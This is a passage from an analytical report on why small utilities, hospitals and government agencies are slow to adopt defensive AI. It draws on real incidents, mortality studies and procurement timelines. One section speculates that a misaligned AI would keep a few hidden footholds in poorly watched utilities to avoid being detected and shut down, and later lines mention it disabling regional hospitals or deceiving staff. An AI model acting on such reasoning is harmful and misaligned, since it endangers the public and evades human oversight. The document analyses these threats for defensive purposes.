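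The Spanish data show a second gap, in the use of AI for security. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 45.4% use AI for security, compared with 29.2% of those with 50 to 249 and 16.7% of those with 10 to 49. If these are shares of AI users, this gap multiplies the gap in general use. Suppose that 40% of large firms and 15% of small ones use AI (both numbers are invented). Then 18% of all large firms would use AI for security, compared with 2.5% of all small ones. Large firms' rate would be about seven times that of small firms for security, but less than three times for AI use in general.

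The imbalance looks even greater among federal agencies, though the small ones might not be behind at all per employee. In 2025 agencies with more than 15,000 employees averaged 211 AI use cases, those with 1,000 to 14,999 averaged 48, and smaller ones averaged five. Large agencies' share of the total also rose from 69% to 76% in a year. But a large agency has at least 15 times as many employees as a small one, and often far more, so it has many more tasks it could use AI for. Better evidence of a lag is that no small agency reported a use case in 2023, while 11 did in 2025.

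### How long is the lag?

European data on firms' general use of AI give a rough estimate of how many years some countries lag behind the EU average. In Romania, 5.2% of firms used AI in 2025, less than the EU average of 7.7% in 2021, so the country was more than four years behind. Poland and Bulgaria, at 8.4% and 8.5%, were roughly two years behind, at about the EU average for 2023. Denmark had reached 42%. These countries all belong to one wealthy bloc, so the lag in poorer countries is likely to be longer.

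No such estimate is possible for defensive AI, because none of these series tracks its use over time. The latest federal inventory and Eurostat survey describe 2025, and the British survey describes 2023, so all three also predate the release of Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026. The American business survey covers a later period but doesn't report security uses separately.

The lag in general AI use is still a plausible minimum for the lag in defensive tools that an organization's own staff must install and operate. A firm that has found no use for a chatbot, which takes minutes to set up, is unlikely to have connected a flaw-finding model to its control systems. Subsidies or a serious attack could lead a firm to adopt defensive tools first. A vendor can also add defensive AI to a product that the firm already runs, and a manager unaware of the change might tell a survey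 that the firm uses no AI.

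## Why are small utilities and local governments poorly defended?

Many small utilities and local governments lack security measures that long predate generative AI, such as passwords on their equipment. Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect used to be a reasonable gamble for most organizations, because there were too few skilled attackers to reach them all. They expect the gamble to stop being reasonable as AI makes attacks cheap.

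### A gamble that used to pay

In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of prompt patching, 40% had adopted two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff security training in the past year. The survey covers businesses of all kinds in one rich country, so it is at best a rough guide to an American waterworks or town hall. Companies also tend to raise their security spending sharply after a successful attack, which suggests their managers had not expected one.

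Most of those managers were right not to expect an attack. A criminal attacks when the expected return exceeds the cost, and before AI much of that cost was the skilled labor needed to choose a target, adapt the attack and find a way through an unfamiliar network. Few people had the training, and software companies offered many of them comfortable legal jobs. Those who turned to crime risked arrest, and their own governments sometimes restrained them to avoid diplomatic trouble. There were therefore many more vulnerable organizations than attackers had time for.

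Suppose a successful attack would cost a town $500,000, and security good enough to stop every attack costs $50,000 a year. If the yearly chance of a successful attack is 2%, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, so the town saves money on average by doing nothing. The security is worth buying once the chance passes 10%.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to raise that chance in several ways. An attacker can leave most of the work to an AI system and run many attacks at once, and people with little training can attempt attacks with guidance from a model. Investigators also lose clues such as reused code and working hours, which they have often used to identify attackers. Attacks may come sooner after a flaw becomes public. One of the pair exploited several serious flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, working only from the published descriptions and the software's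 change history.

Waiting until the first attack to spend money on security is risky for a town. Murphy and Stone use the credit agency Equifax to show why. Years before its 2017 data breach, an internal audit found eight deficiencies in how Equifax handled patches, but the company did not act on the audit's recommendations in time. When a critical patch came out in March 2017, staff installed it on most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans, and Equifax did not notice the intrusion for 76 days.

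Equifax had a security executive, regular audits and a staffed IT department. A town with none of these will probably take longer to reform, and in a wave of attacks it would compete with every other victim for the same few specialists. Much of the harm from an attack also falls on people outside the organization, so managers can ignore it, especially at a water utility, whose customers usually cannot switch suppliers.

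Murphy and Stone consider the objection that attackers have held back mainly for fear of provoking governments, in which case cheaper attacks would matter less. They reply that attackers cannot predict the damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of gasoline in the American South, denied intending such widespread disruption. They add that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows. This is a good answer for criminals but a weaker one for state hackers, because a government can order them to stop or start.

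### When the attacker wants a foothold

The model above describes attackers who want money. Murphy and Stone mention misaligned AIs only as tools that would willingly write attack code for a criminal. A misaligned AI acting for itself might care more about footholds, meaning hidden access it could use later to disrupt a service or reach other organizations.

Poverty would then protect a utility much less. A village waterworks can pay almost no ransom, which makes it a poor target for a criminal, but its value as a foothold depends on who needs the water. Philip Stupak, the former White House cyber official quoted in MeriTalk, warns that adversaries could target a small water provider to disrupt the data centers that rely on it. (An AI running in one of those data centers would have a reason to leave the cooling alone.)

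An AI that could run many copies of itself would also no longer be short of skilled labor, though each copy would use computing time that the AI could put to other uses. But discovery could harm the AI much more than it harms a criminal. A criminal who loses access to one victim can try the next. If a single intrusion were traced to a misaligned AI, its developer might shut it down and search for others, so each additional target puts the AI's whole plan at risk.

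That risk gives a misaligned AI reason to keep only a few footholds, in places where they are valuable and nobody is watching. Small utilities are poorly watched, but access to a pump controller is of little use beyond controlling the pumps. A utility facing such an AI can no longer assume that it is too poor to attack, although most utilities might still escape because the AI would need only some of them.

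State hackers are the closest observed comparison, since they also often want access more than money. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, describes an August 2026 advisory about unidentified hackers who were studying American industrial controllers. The agencies thought the hackers probably planned to monitor their targets over a long period to prepare for later disruption.

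### Too few people and too little money

Small utilities have one to three technical employees and nobody to spare for security. Stupak says that in medium-sized utilities, separate groups for office computers and plant equipment share the security work, while large utilities have a mature security organization. To improve, a small district can give the job to an existing employee, borrow staff from the county or pay an outside firm.

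Hiring a specialist for every utility is unrealistic. It would take about 45,000 hires just to cover the American community water systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people. The specialists would also need an unusual combination of skills. Participants at the conference where Stupak spoke said that water staff need to learn the basics of computer security, and that security professionals need to learn how operational technology works. Murphy and Stone expect the general shortage of security workers to grow, and a small town can rarely match what a bank or software company pays.

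Money is short for most other security needs as well. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, writes that most US utilities cannot afford the tools they need, and that many also lack the staff and technical capacity to integrate them. Greig also reports that 97% of utilities have less than $100 million in annual revenue, according to three companies that had just launched a free program for them. Some utilities below that ceiling have substantial budgets, so the figure measures how many are eligible for help, not how many are poor.

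Shared services could spread the cost of specialists across many towns, but the federal government has withdrawn some of its support for them. CISA stopped funding the threat-sharing center MS-ISAC at the end of September 2025, and the center moved to paid membership. In October 2026 Greig described federal efforts to improve utilities' security as stagnant, with states writing their own rules instead. CISA published a new strategy the same month, in which it commits to helping operators modernize their equipment and detect unusual activity. The strategy may help eventually, but it doesn't give small utilities money to hire staff.

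Utilities also learn less than they could from attacks on other utilities. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* quotes Michael Garcia of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition as saying that no federal regulation requires local utilities to report hacks.

### Why plant equipment is hard to patch

Most of the equipment at issue consists of programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps or valves in response. Owners often keep a working controller for well over a decade, because replacing it means rewiring and retesting the machinery around it.

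Manufacturers stop supporting a model of industrial controller long before every owner has replaced it. The FBI and US Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that unsupported devices get no more security patches and that hackers routinely target them for this reason. If an AI tool finds a new flaw in one of these controllers, the manufacturer will probably never fix it, so the owner has to replace the device or isolate it from the network.

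Even when a patch exists, there may be no convenient time to install it. A town needs water at all hours, so staff must run the pumps by hand or switch to a spare while they update a controller. The FBI and EPA recommend keeping each controller's key switch in a position that blocks changes to its program, and moving it only during an update. Staff should also check the program before locking it again. Following this advice may require someone who understands the program to visit every pumping station.

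At a small utility that person is often a contractor, and relying on contractors creates its own weaknesses. The FBI and EPA suspect that contractors set up similar networks for many customers, which would let an attacker reuse one method against all of them. CISA (2026) warns that operators, vendors and contractors have installed cellular modems that may not appear in records or routine scans. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems, told Greig that most owners of exposed controllers are unaware of the exposure because an outside vendor created it.

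A utility therefore cannot protect such a controller just by buying an AI tool that reviews code or monitors the office network, because someone first has to find out that the modem exists.

### The attacks on water systems in July 2026

Attackers exploited these weaknesses in the summer of 2026. On the night of July 26 and the following morning, they targeted about 30 water systems in Minnesota. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, and CBS News later counted a dozen states. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA's count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted that month. Some of these may not have been breached, although Greig describes the count as breaches of more than 100 utilities. The true total could be higher, since utilities were not required to report incidents.

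The attackers simply looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, often through a cellular modem with no firewall in between. Many had no password, security experts told CBS News. The attackers then changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it. At least one organization also found altered control programs at several sites.

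Many similar targets remained. On the day of CISA's alert, the internet-scanning company Censys (2026) counted 4,148 devices reachable from the internet that were made by Rockwell, the manufacturer of the controllers in the FBI's reports. That count is not limited to water utilities.

The physical effects included flooding and loss of water pressure. Low pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so some utilities told customers to boil their water. The Clayton County Water Authority in Georgia, which has 300,000 customers, issued a boil-water notice and restored service within hours. Other utilities ran their equipment by hand for longer. Officials reported no contamination, though according to a Minnesota law enforcement memo, the attackers' likely aim was to cause pressure loss and then contamination.

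Officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States. But at the end of July, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has US officials* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that they had made no formal finding and were wary of false flags, attacks staged to look like someone else's. CISA's August guidance still named no attacker. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that pro-Iranian hackers were increasingly targeting water and other sectors, according to *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Report, 2026). He was speaking about the war in general, and his statement does not establish who carried out the July attacks.

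There is no public evidence that the July attackers used AI. They could have used it undetected, but they hardly needed it to change the settings of a controller with no password. There is better evidence of AI use in other campaigns. In the August advisory that Greig describes, the NSA, FBI and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, though the agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation.

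Sabin (2026) reports in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers appears to be building AI into its operations. The security firm Recorded Future found signs that the group had set up software for using several AI models through one interface. It also saw traffic between servers probably linked to the group and servers hosting Anthropic's Claude. But the firm has not established whether either AI or the group's own servers played a part in recent attacks on refrigeration systems in Europe.

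These attacks support Murphy and Stone's conclusion better than their explanation. Small utilities that had long escaped notice did become targets, but the method was already easy before AI. Attackers may have become more willing to use it. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Sabin that hackers had "taken the gloves off," and Sabin reports that geopolitics is driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI is. If so, many utilities had been relying on the restraint of foreign governments as well as on the shortage of skilled criminals.

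The July attacks are also poor evidence of a lag in defensive AI specifically, because a password and a firewall would have stopped most of what the agencies describe. Utilities that have gone without these for years will probably be slow to adopt anything that takes more work.

### Physical limits on the damage

Getting into a controller is much easier than using it to wreck a plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a review by the security firm Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached machinery. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer set refrigeration valves so that liquid flooded the compressors and destroyed them, which required some engineering knowledge. The creators of ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water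 plants, apparently lacked such knowledge. The program had no working function for changing the chlorine or pressure, and a logic error made it delete itself before it could reach that step.

AI could supply the engineering knowledge that some attackers lack. Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate six months of research on a brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. This may overstate what attackers would save, because Claroty already knew what the research should find, which makes the task easier to direct and check, and because it sells protection against such attacks. But even a much smaller saving would help attackers who already have access and lack only the engineering.

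A utility that can run its pumps by hand can limit the harm from a cyberattack even if it can't stop the attacker. The FBI and EPA found that the harm at each utility depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Ukraine's electricity distributors also relied on manual operation in December 2015, when hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged the remote-control equipment, so the companies had to keep operating some substations manually for weeks.

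Manual operation takes staff that small utilities lack. Two employees can keep a few pumps running for a day or two, but they may not be able to run a dozen sites for a month, and neighboring towns cannot lend staff if they are under attack too. People also forget how to run a plant by hand, so the FBI and EPA recommend regular practice.

Engineers can reduce the need for such heroics by limiting what the equipment can do. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, calls its version consequence-driven engineering. Steffenson outlines the steps in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. An operator identifies the functions that must never fail, works out how its equipment performs them, and redesigns the plant so that no digital command can cause the worst failures.

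A spring-loaded relief valve is a simple example. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worries that hackers could raise the water pressure until pipes burst. A relief valve of the right size opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the controller sends. Similarly, a small enough chemical pump can't deliver a dangerous dose even if an attacker runs it at full speed.

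Steffenson, who manages research in this area at the laboratory, argues that redesign is becoming competitive on cost because ordinary security needs ever more tools and analysts. He gives no figures, and even a one-time expense can be too much for a town that has put off replacing its controllers. Redesign also prevents only failures the engineers anticipated, and it may still allow smaller disruptions, such as a day without water.

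For those worst failures, though, the protection works no matter how skilled an AI attacker is. A misaligned AI can't hack a valve that has no computer attached. It would need a robot or a person at the site to shut the valve, and it might have to deceive an employee into doing so.

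## Why do hospitals remain easy to disrupt?

A hospital can go back to pen and paper when its computers fail, but its doctors may then have no access to old scans, test results or a patient's list of allergies. According to SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare*, hospitals designed their paper procedures for outages of hours, not weeks. Criminals exploit this with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until it pays. The danger to patients puts a hospital under pressure to pay quickly.

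### Many machines and no quiet hours

Hospitals have many medical devices on the same network as their office computers. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of 59 studies, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that intensive care units often have the most devices. Their ventilators, monitors, dialysis machines and infusion pumps (which deliver drugs at a set rate) all use the network. Staff accounts they collected from Reddit describe attacks that also disabled ward alarms, laboratory refrigerators and electronic door locks.

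Expensive medical equipment, like a utility's pump controllers, often stays in use long after its software stops getting patches.

Doctors and nurses share computers on the wards and move between them throughout a shift. Logging in at every stop takes time away from patients, so staff may leave a session open or share a password. Outside companies run other systems the hospital needs, such as laboratories and billing. The emergency department never closes, so IT staff can never safely turn everything off.

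### How a patch reaches a scanner

In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. A hospital's IT department could test and install it on an office computer overnight. Patching an MRI scanner takes longer, even if its control computer runs the same version of Windows, because the hospital usually can't change that computer itself. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that vendors generally managed such equipment in England's National Health Service, and that their support was often poor.

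The scanner's manufacturer therefore has to test the patch first, typically by installing it on a test machine and checking that the scanner still measures and stores images correctly. If it does, the manufacturer approves the patch for that model and tells its customers. The hospital then works out which of its scanners need the patch, which is hard if its equipment list is out of date. It books an engineer, reschedules that day's patients and takes the scanner out of use. Before patients return, the engineer scans a test object of known shape to check that the images are accurate.

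Technicians also have to find infusion pumps before they can update them. A hospital can own hundreds, which move between wards with patients, and technicians can't update a pump while it is giving someone a drug. As a result, a hospital may update its last pump long after its first.

In 2017, some scanners still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, so the patching process could not start for them. The hospital could protect such a scanner by taking it off the network, but staff might then have to move images by hand.

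### WannaCry, Change Healthcare and Synnovis

On May 12, 2017, about two months after the patch came out, the WannaCry ransomware began spreading around the world through the same flaw. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent two alerts asking hospitals to install the patch, but no national body had a formal way to check whether they had done so. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals and related services, and none had passed.

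The WannaCry ransomware locked devices at 34 trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts had no reported infection but were still disrupted, some because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total, but that count excludes devices that hospitals disconnected to protect them.

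The emergency response lasted a week. It would probably have lasted longer if a researcher had not stopped the program from locking more devices by finding a kill switch on the first evening. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which was still supported, so unsupported software was not the main problem. The National Audit Office says that managing internet-facing firewalls better would have protected even unpatched machines.

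The cyberattack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 disrupted hospitals whose own computers were working normally. The company, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, passed claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, handling about 15 billion transactions a year. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers had entered through a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication. When Change Healthcare disconnected its systems, many hospitals could not bill insurers or confirm that a patient's treatment was covered.

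In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial effects and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. These figures are self-reported and come from the hospitals' lobby group, but they suggest how many hospitals depended on one company. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and still needed weeks to restore the main payment services and months to restore the rest.

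Synnovis, which ran laboratory tests for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London, was another supplier whose failure hurt its customers. In June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin locked the company's files, which delayed blood tests for hospitals. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures. The disruption lasted for months, and Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm.

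A patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

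### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Large hospital networks still suffer long outages. In May 2025 ransomware hit Kettering Health, which runs 14 medical centers in Ohio. The network cancelled elective procedures and took about two weeks to restore its electronic records.

The University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only Level 1 trauma center for the most serious injuries, recovered much faster from a breach in October 2026. It detected the breach at about 11:30 on a Monday morning and told staff to shut down and unplug their computers about 40 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). Associated Press' *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients* (2026) reports that the system also cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics. Ambulances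 went elsewhere for about two hours, and the hospitals were open again that day.

An extortion group called BYOD claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. The health system disputes the extent of the attack, and EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) cites officials who say it reached end-user devices but no core servers. If they are right, that would help explain the quick recovery.

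Small hospitals were disrupted too. An outage at Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri affected records, imaging transfers and the routing of emergency patients. A ransomware group claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed an attack by mid-September, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). Topping's *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (2026) describes a November incident that delayed prescriptions. Attackers would not have needed AI for these disruptions, since ransomware groups were causing similar ones years before capable models existed.

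### Do attacks kill patients?

*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, gives the best estimate of how often attacks kill, which single cases like the death in London can't show. The study links 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. Larger and more urban hospitals were more likely to be attacked, but nothing the researchers could observe consistently predicted when an attack would come. A sudden change in the week of an attack was therefore probably caused by it.

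Patient numbers fell by 17–25% that week, depending on the department, and recovered within two to three weeks. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26%, and outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%.

To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack. Such patients tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, even in a normal week. The study removes this difference by subtracting the same gap at comparison hospitals:

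effect = (*P*ₐ − *B*ₐ) − (*P*ₒ − *B*ₒ)

Here *P* is the in-hospital death rate among patients present on the day of discovery, and *B* is the rate among patients whose stay ended in the previous five weeks. The subscript *a* stands for attacked hospitals and *o* for comparison hospitals. One comparison group was hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and the other was hospitals attacked more than five weeks later.

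| Patients | Comparison hospitals | Rise in in-hospital death rate (percentage points) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already admitted | Same state | 0.77 | 20.7% |
| Already admitted | Attacked later | 1.2 | 36.0% |
| Already admitted, 31 most severe attacks | Range across both groups | 1.28–1.87 | 35.9–55.3% |
| Already admitted, Black patients | Range across both groups | 2.20–2.27 | 61.8–73.0% |
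| Admitted in the first week | Range across both groups | 0.43–0.54 | 12.6–14.5% |

These figures come from a working paper, and the first is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.07). The last row is harder to interpret because hospitals change which patients they accept during an attack.

The version published in 2026 puts the rise in deaths among patients already admitted at 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The draft put it at 20.7%. The published appendix by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay uses hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, which probably explains most of the difference. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the choice of comparison hospitals, though both comparisons show more deaths.

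The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Attacks may have hastened some deaths that would have come within weeks anyway, or the data may be too noisy to show a lasting effect. Straw and colleagues report that the team estimated a total of 69–76 deaths among Medicare patients over six years, or about one a month. The data exclude younger patients and those in private Medicare plans, so the full number is probably higher.

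Short attacks may do less harm. A study of WannaCry, which a kill switch stopped within a day, found no difference in mortality between the week of the attack and a normal week.

### When patients go to the hospital next door

An attack on one hospital also crowds nearby hospitals. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four San Diego hospitals for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared two nearby emergency departments in the four weeks before, during and after the attack. During the attack, daily visits rose from 218 to 251, and ambulance arrivals over the four weeks rose from 1,741 to 2,354. The number of patients who left before seeing a clinician more than doubled, from 158 to 360.

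The study has no comparison group from another region, and visits stayed at 239 a day after the attack ended, so part of the increase may have had another cause, such as people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. Visits during the attack were 15% higher than in the period before it, but only about 10% higher than the average of the periods before and after.

The departments seem to have coped well with strokes. Confirmed cases rose from 22 to 47, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan went from 19 minutes to 18. Cardiac arrest patients may have fared much worse. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, in which the share of patients surviving an out-of-hospital arrest with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The lower figure could be one survivor out of 22, so this result probably depends on very few people. McGlave and colleagues studied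 far more hospitals, but only Medicare patients, and found no rise in mortality at neighboring hospitals.

All these estimates come from attacks that left most nearby hospitals working. McGlave and colleagues conclude that neighboring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients. If an attacker disabled every hospital in a region at once, those patients would have no working hospital nearby, and deaths could rise much more than proportionally to the number of hospitals attacked. A misaligned AI able to run many attacks in parallel might attempt this, and so might a criminal group that broke into a supplier the hospitals all shared.

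### Rural hospitals and poorer countries

Large urban hospitals are not clearly harder to break into. Of the trusts that WannaCry infected, 68% had more staff than the median trust. Some told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. Large systems do have an advantage after an attack, because they can pay specialists to rebuild their networks and can move patients between their own sites.

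Rural American hospitals often lack the money for stronger cybersecurity. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) lists low patient volumes, rising supply costs and changes in federal policy among their financial problems. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an average hospital loses 0.5–1% of its annual revenue in an attack, before paying for investigators or lawyers. Most hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits, so a hospital with a 1% margin could lose most of a year's surplus.

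Rural patients also have to travel farther when their hospital is attacked. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times as far from an attacked rural hospital as from an attacked urban one, in both distance and travel time. An ambulance diversion that adds 5 minutes in a city might therefore add 20 to 35 minutes in the country, which could be fatal for someone having a heart attack.

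Very little research covers hospitals in the poorest countries. The 59 studies in the review by Straw and colleagues, which included only papers in English, come from 13 countries, mostly rich ones. India, Lebanon and South Africa are the main exceptions, and the World Bank classifies none of them as low-income. In the South African cases, compromised testing facilities delayed diagnoses, most often in general surgery and kidney medicine, and clinicians used Gmail and social media when hospital communications failed.

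A hospital that keeps its records on paper has less for ransomware to lock. It becomes more vulnerable as it moves them onto computers, particularly if a donor or ministry pays for the computers but not for backups or for staff who could rebuild the system. If it is the only hospital in its district, it also has no neighbor to take its patients during an attack.

### Which weaknesses could defensive AI reduce?

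Defensive AI would probably help most with keeping attackers out of ordinary computers. McGlave and colleagues write that ransomware groups typically get in through deceptive emails or known flaws in widely used software. AI tools can filter the emails, find unpatched machines and check firewall settings. Hospitals could have avoided WannaCry by acting on warnings from such tools, but they could also have avoided it by acting on the alerts they had already received.

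AI could also detect intrusions sooner and shorten a hospital's response time, which was about 40 minutes in New Mexico. Letting it disconnect devices automatically is riskier, because a false alarm could do some of the same damage as an attack. Many of the trusts disrupted by WannaCry had no infection and had disconnected themselves. A hospital could let the AI isolate an office computer automatically but require a nurse's approval before it disconnects a monitor attached to a patient.

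Device manufacturers could use AI to find flaws in their code and test patches faster, which would shorten the wait for scanner updates. The hospital would still need a technician to install each update and a time when the scanner was free. Updating pumps would be faster if the hospital had spares to swap in. For a scanner that no longer gets patches, AI can do little more than monitor network traffic for signs of trouble until the hospital replaces the scanner.

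Defensive AI at a hospital would not have prevented the attacks on its suppliers Change Healthcare or Synnovis, because the attackers did not need to enter the hospital's network. Better defenses at a supplier would protect all its customers. Hospitals can also arrange for a second laboratory to take over, but that laboratory needs spare machines and staff, and someone has to drive the blood samples there.

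## How do procurement and regulation slow the use of defensive AI?

A public body that wants an AI security tool, and has the staff to run it, may still wait years for money and approvals. Part of the delay comes from budget and purchasing rules that apply to almost everything a government buys. Security, safety and privacy rules, many of which predate such tools, add to it.

### A purchase from request to daily use

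Suppose a civilian US agency decides at the start of April 2026 to buy an AI tool that searches the agency's software for flaws. The tool runs in the vendor's cloud and costs about $2 million. The agency has no spare money, so it has to request it in its next budget.

| Step | Dates | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|
| Agency prepares its budget request | April to September 2026 | Federal budget calendar |
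| White House and Congress settle the budget | September 2026 to October 1, 2027 | Federal budget calendar |
| Government reviews the security of the vendor's cloud service | Alongside the two steps above | Over a year on average in mid-2024 |
| Tender and contract award | October 1, 2027 to February 28, 2028 | 150 days, a military planning figure |
| Agency gives its own security approval | March to May 2028 | Assumed |
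| Integration with the agency's systems | June to September 2028 | Assumed |
| Staff training | October and November 2028 | Assumed |

The tool is in daily use by December 2028, 32 months after the agency decided to buy it. The last nine months are a guess, but the first 18 follow from the budget calendar, because agencies send their requests to the White House about a year before the fiscal year starts. Those 18 months could easily be longer, because Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a temporary budget, which usually bars agencies from starting anything new.

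The 150-day figure comes from Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a planning table for services worth $50,000 to $7 million. Civilian agencies may be faster. In an older analysis reported by Federal News Network, the Department of Homeland Security averaged 47 days, though the average across agencies had risen by 72% in five years.

Large contracts take much longer to award than small ones. GAO found that for contracts worth $250,000 to $50 million, the Defense Department's median time from inviting offers to awarding the contract fell from 36 to 29 days between 2019 and 2022. For larger contracts, it rose from 185 to 255 days. The figures for smaller contracts include orders under existing contracts, which skip much of the work. GAO's 1995 sample of federal IT purchases showed a similar gap, with contracts under $250,000 taking 158 days on average and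 those of $25 million or more taking 669.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) conducts the security review in the third row, vetting cloud services for the whole federal government. Each agency must then grant its own authority to operate, the formal approval a system needs before it may run on an official network. FedRAMP authorizations took over a year on average in mid-2024, according to the agency that runs the program (GSA, 2025).

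In this example, even a year-long review doesn't delay the agency, because it is waiting for funding anyway. An agency that already has the money could order an approved tool under an existing contract in about a month and, with the same assumed nine months of work, have it running within ten months. If the vendor still needed a year-long review first, that would take 22 months. Faster security reviews therefore mostly help agencies that already have funding.

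FedRAMP doesn't apply to a town waterworks, but the town has its own annual budget and bidding rules, and it often employs nobody whose main job is buying software.

### Grid standards written for devices

Power companies in the United States and much of Canada must follow security standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These standards require a company to identify each "programmable electronic device" that matters to the grid, protect it, and keep evidence that it has done so. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (Folkerth, 2026) explains why this device-by-device approach doesn't work for the cloud. A cloud customer buys a service, which may have no fixed machine behind it. The standards also depend on guarding the edge of a network, whereas cloud security depends more on checking who each user is.

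NERC's CIP standards have over 100 requirements and sub-requirements for the more important grid systems, and cloud providers cannot supply the evidence needed to show compliance, according to Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*. Larger utilities that run such systems in the cloud therefore risk breaking the rules, as Alrich points out in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*. Utilities are allowed to store some sensitive grid information with a cloud provider and to run low-impact control centers in the cloud. *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* reports few known cases of either and attributes this to a lack of guidance from NERC.

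This matters for defensive AI because vendors increasingly sell their best security tools as cloud services. Folkerth, who is on the team drafting new standards, writes that intrusion detection software on a utility's own computers is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud version. NERC (2024) also acknowledges that utilities can get better detection and analysis through the cloud.

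Here larger companies may lag behind smaller ones. Some small power producers already run their control centers in the cloud, and Folkerth notes that a few are growing past 1,500 megawatts, where stricter standards apply. A company that crosses that threshold by building more wind farms could therefore have to give up a security tool.

NERC has been working on the problem for over three years. Pawul and Mosher (2024), in *Cyber Security*, requested a change in July 2023 and revised the request with the drafting team in November 2024. The team spent much of 2025 trying to amend the existing standards, then decided to write a parallel set that companies could adopt one system at a time. It aimed to hold a first vote in September 2026. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that in August the drafts were still out for informal comment and NERC had adopted none of them. If a vote succeeds,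 federal regulators must still approve the standards. Some companies also want field trials first, which would add to the delay but might expose mistakes while they are easy to fix.

### Privacy and device rules in American hospitals

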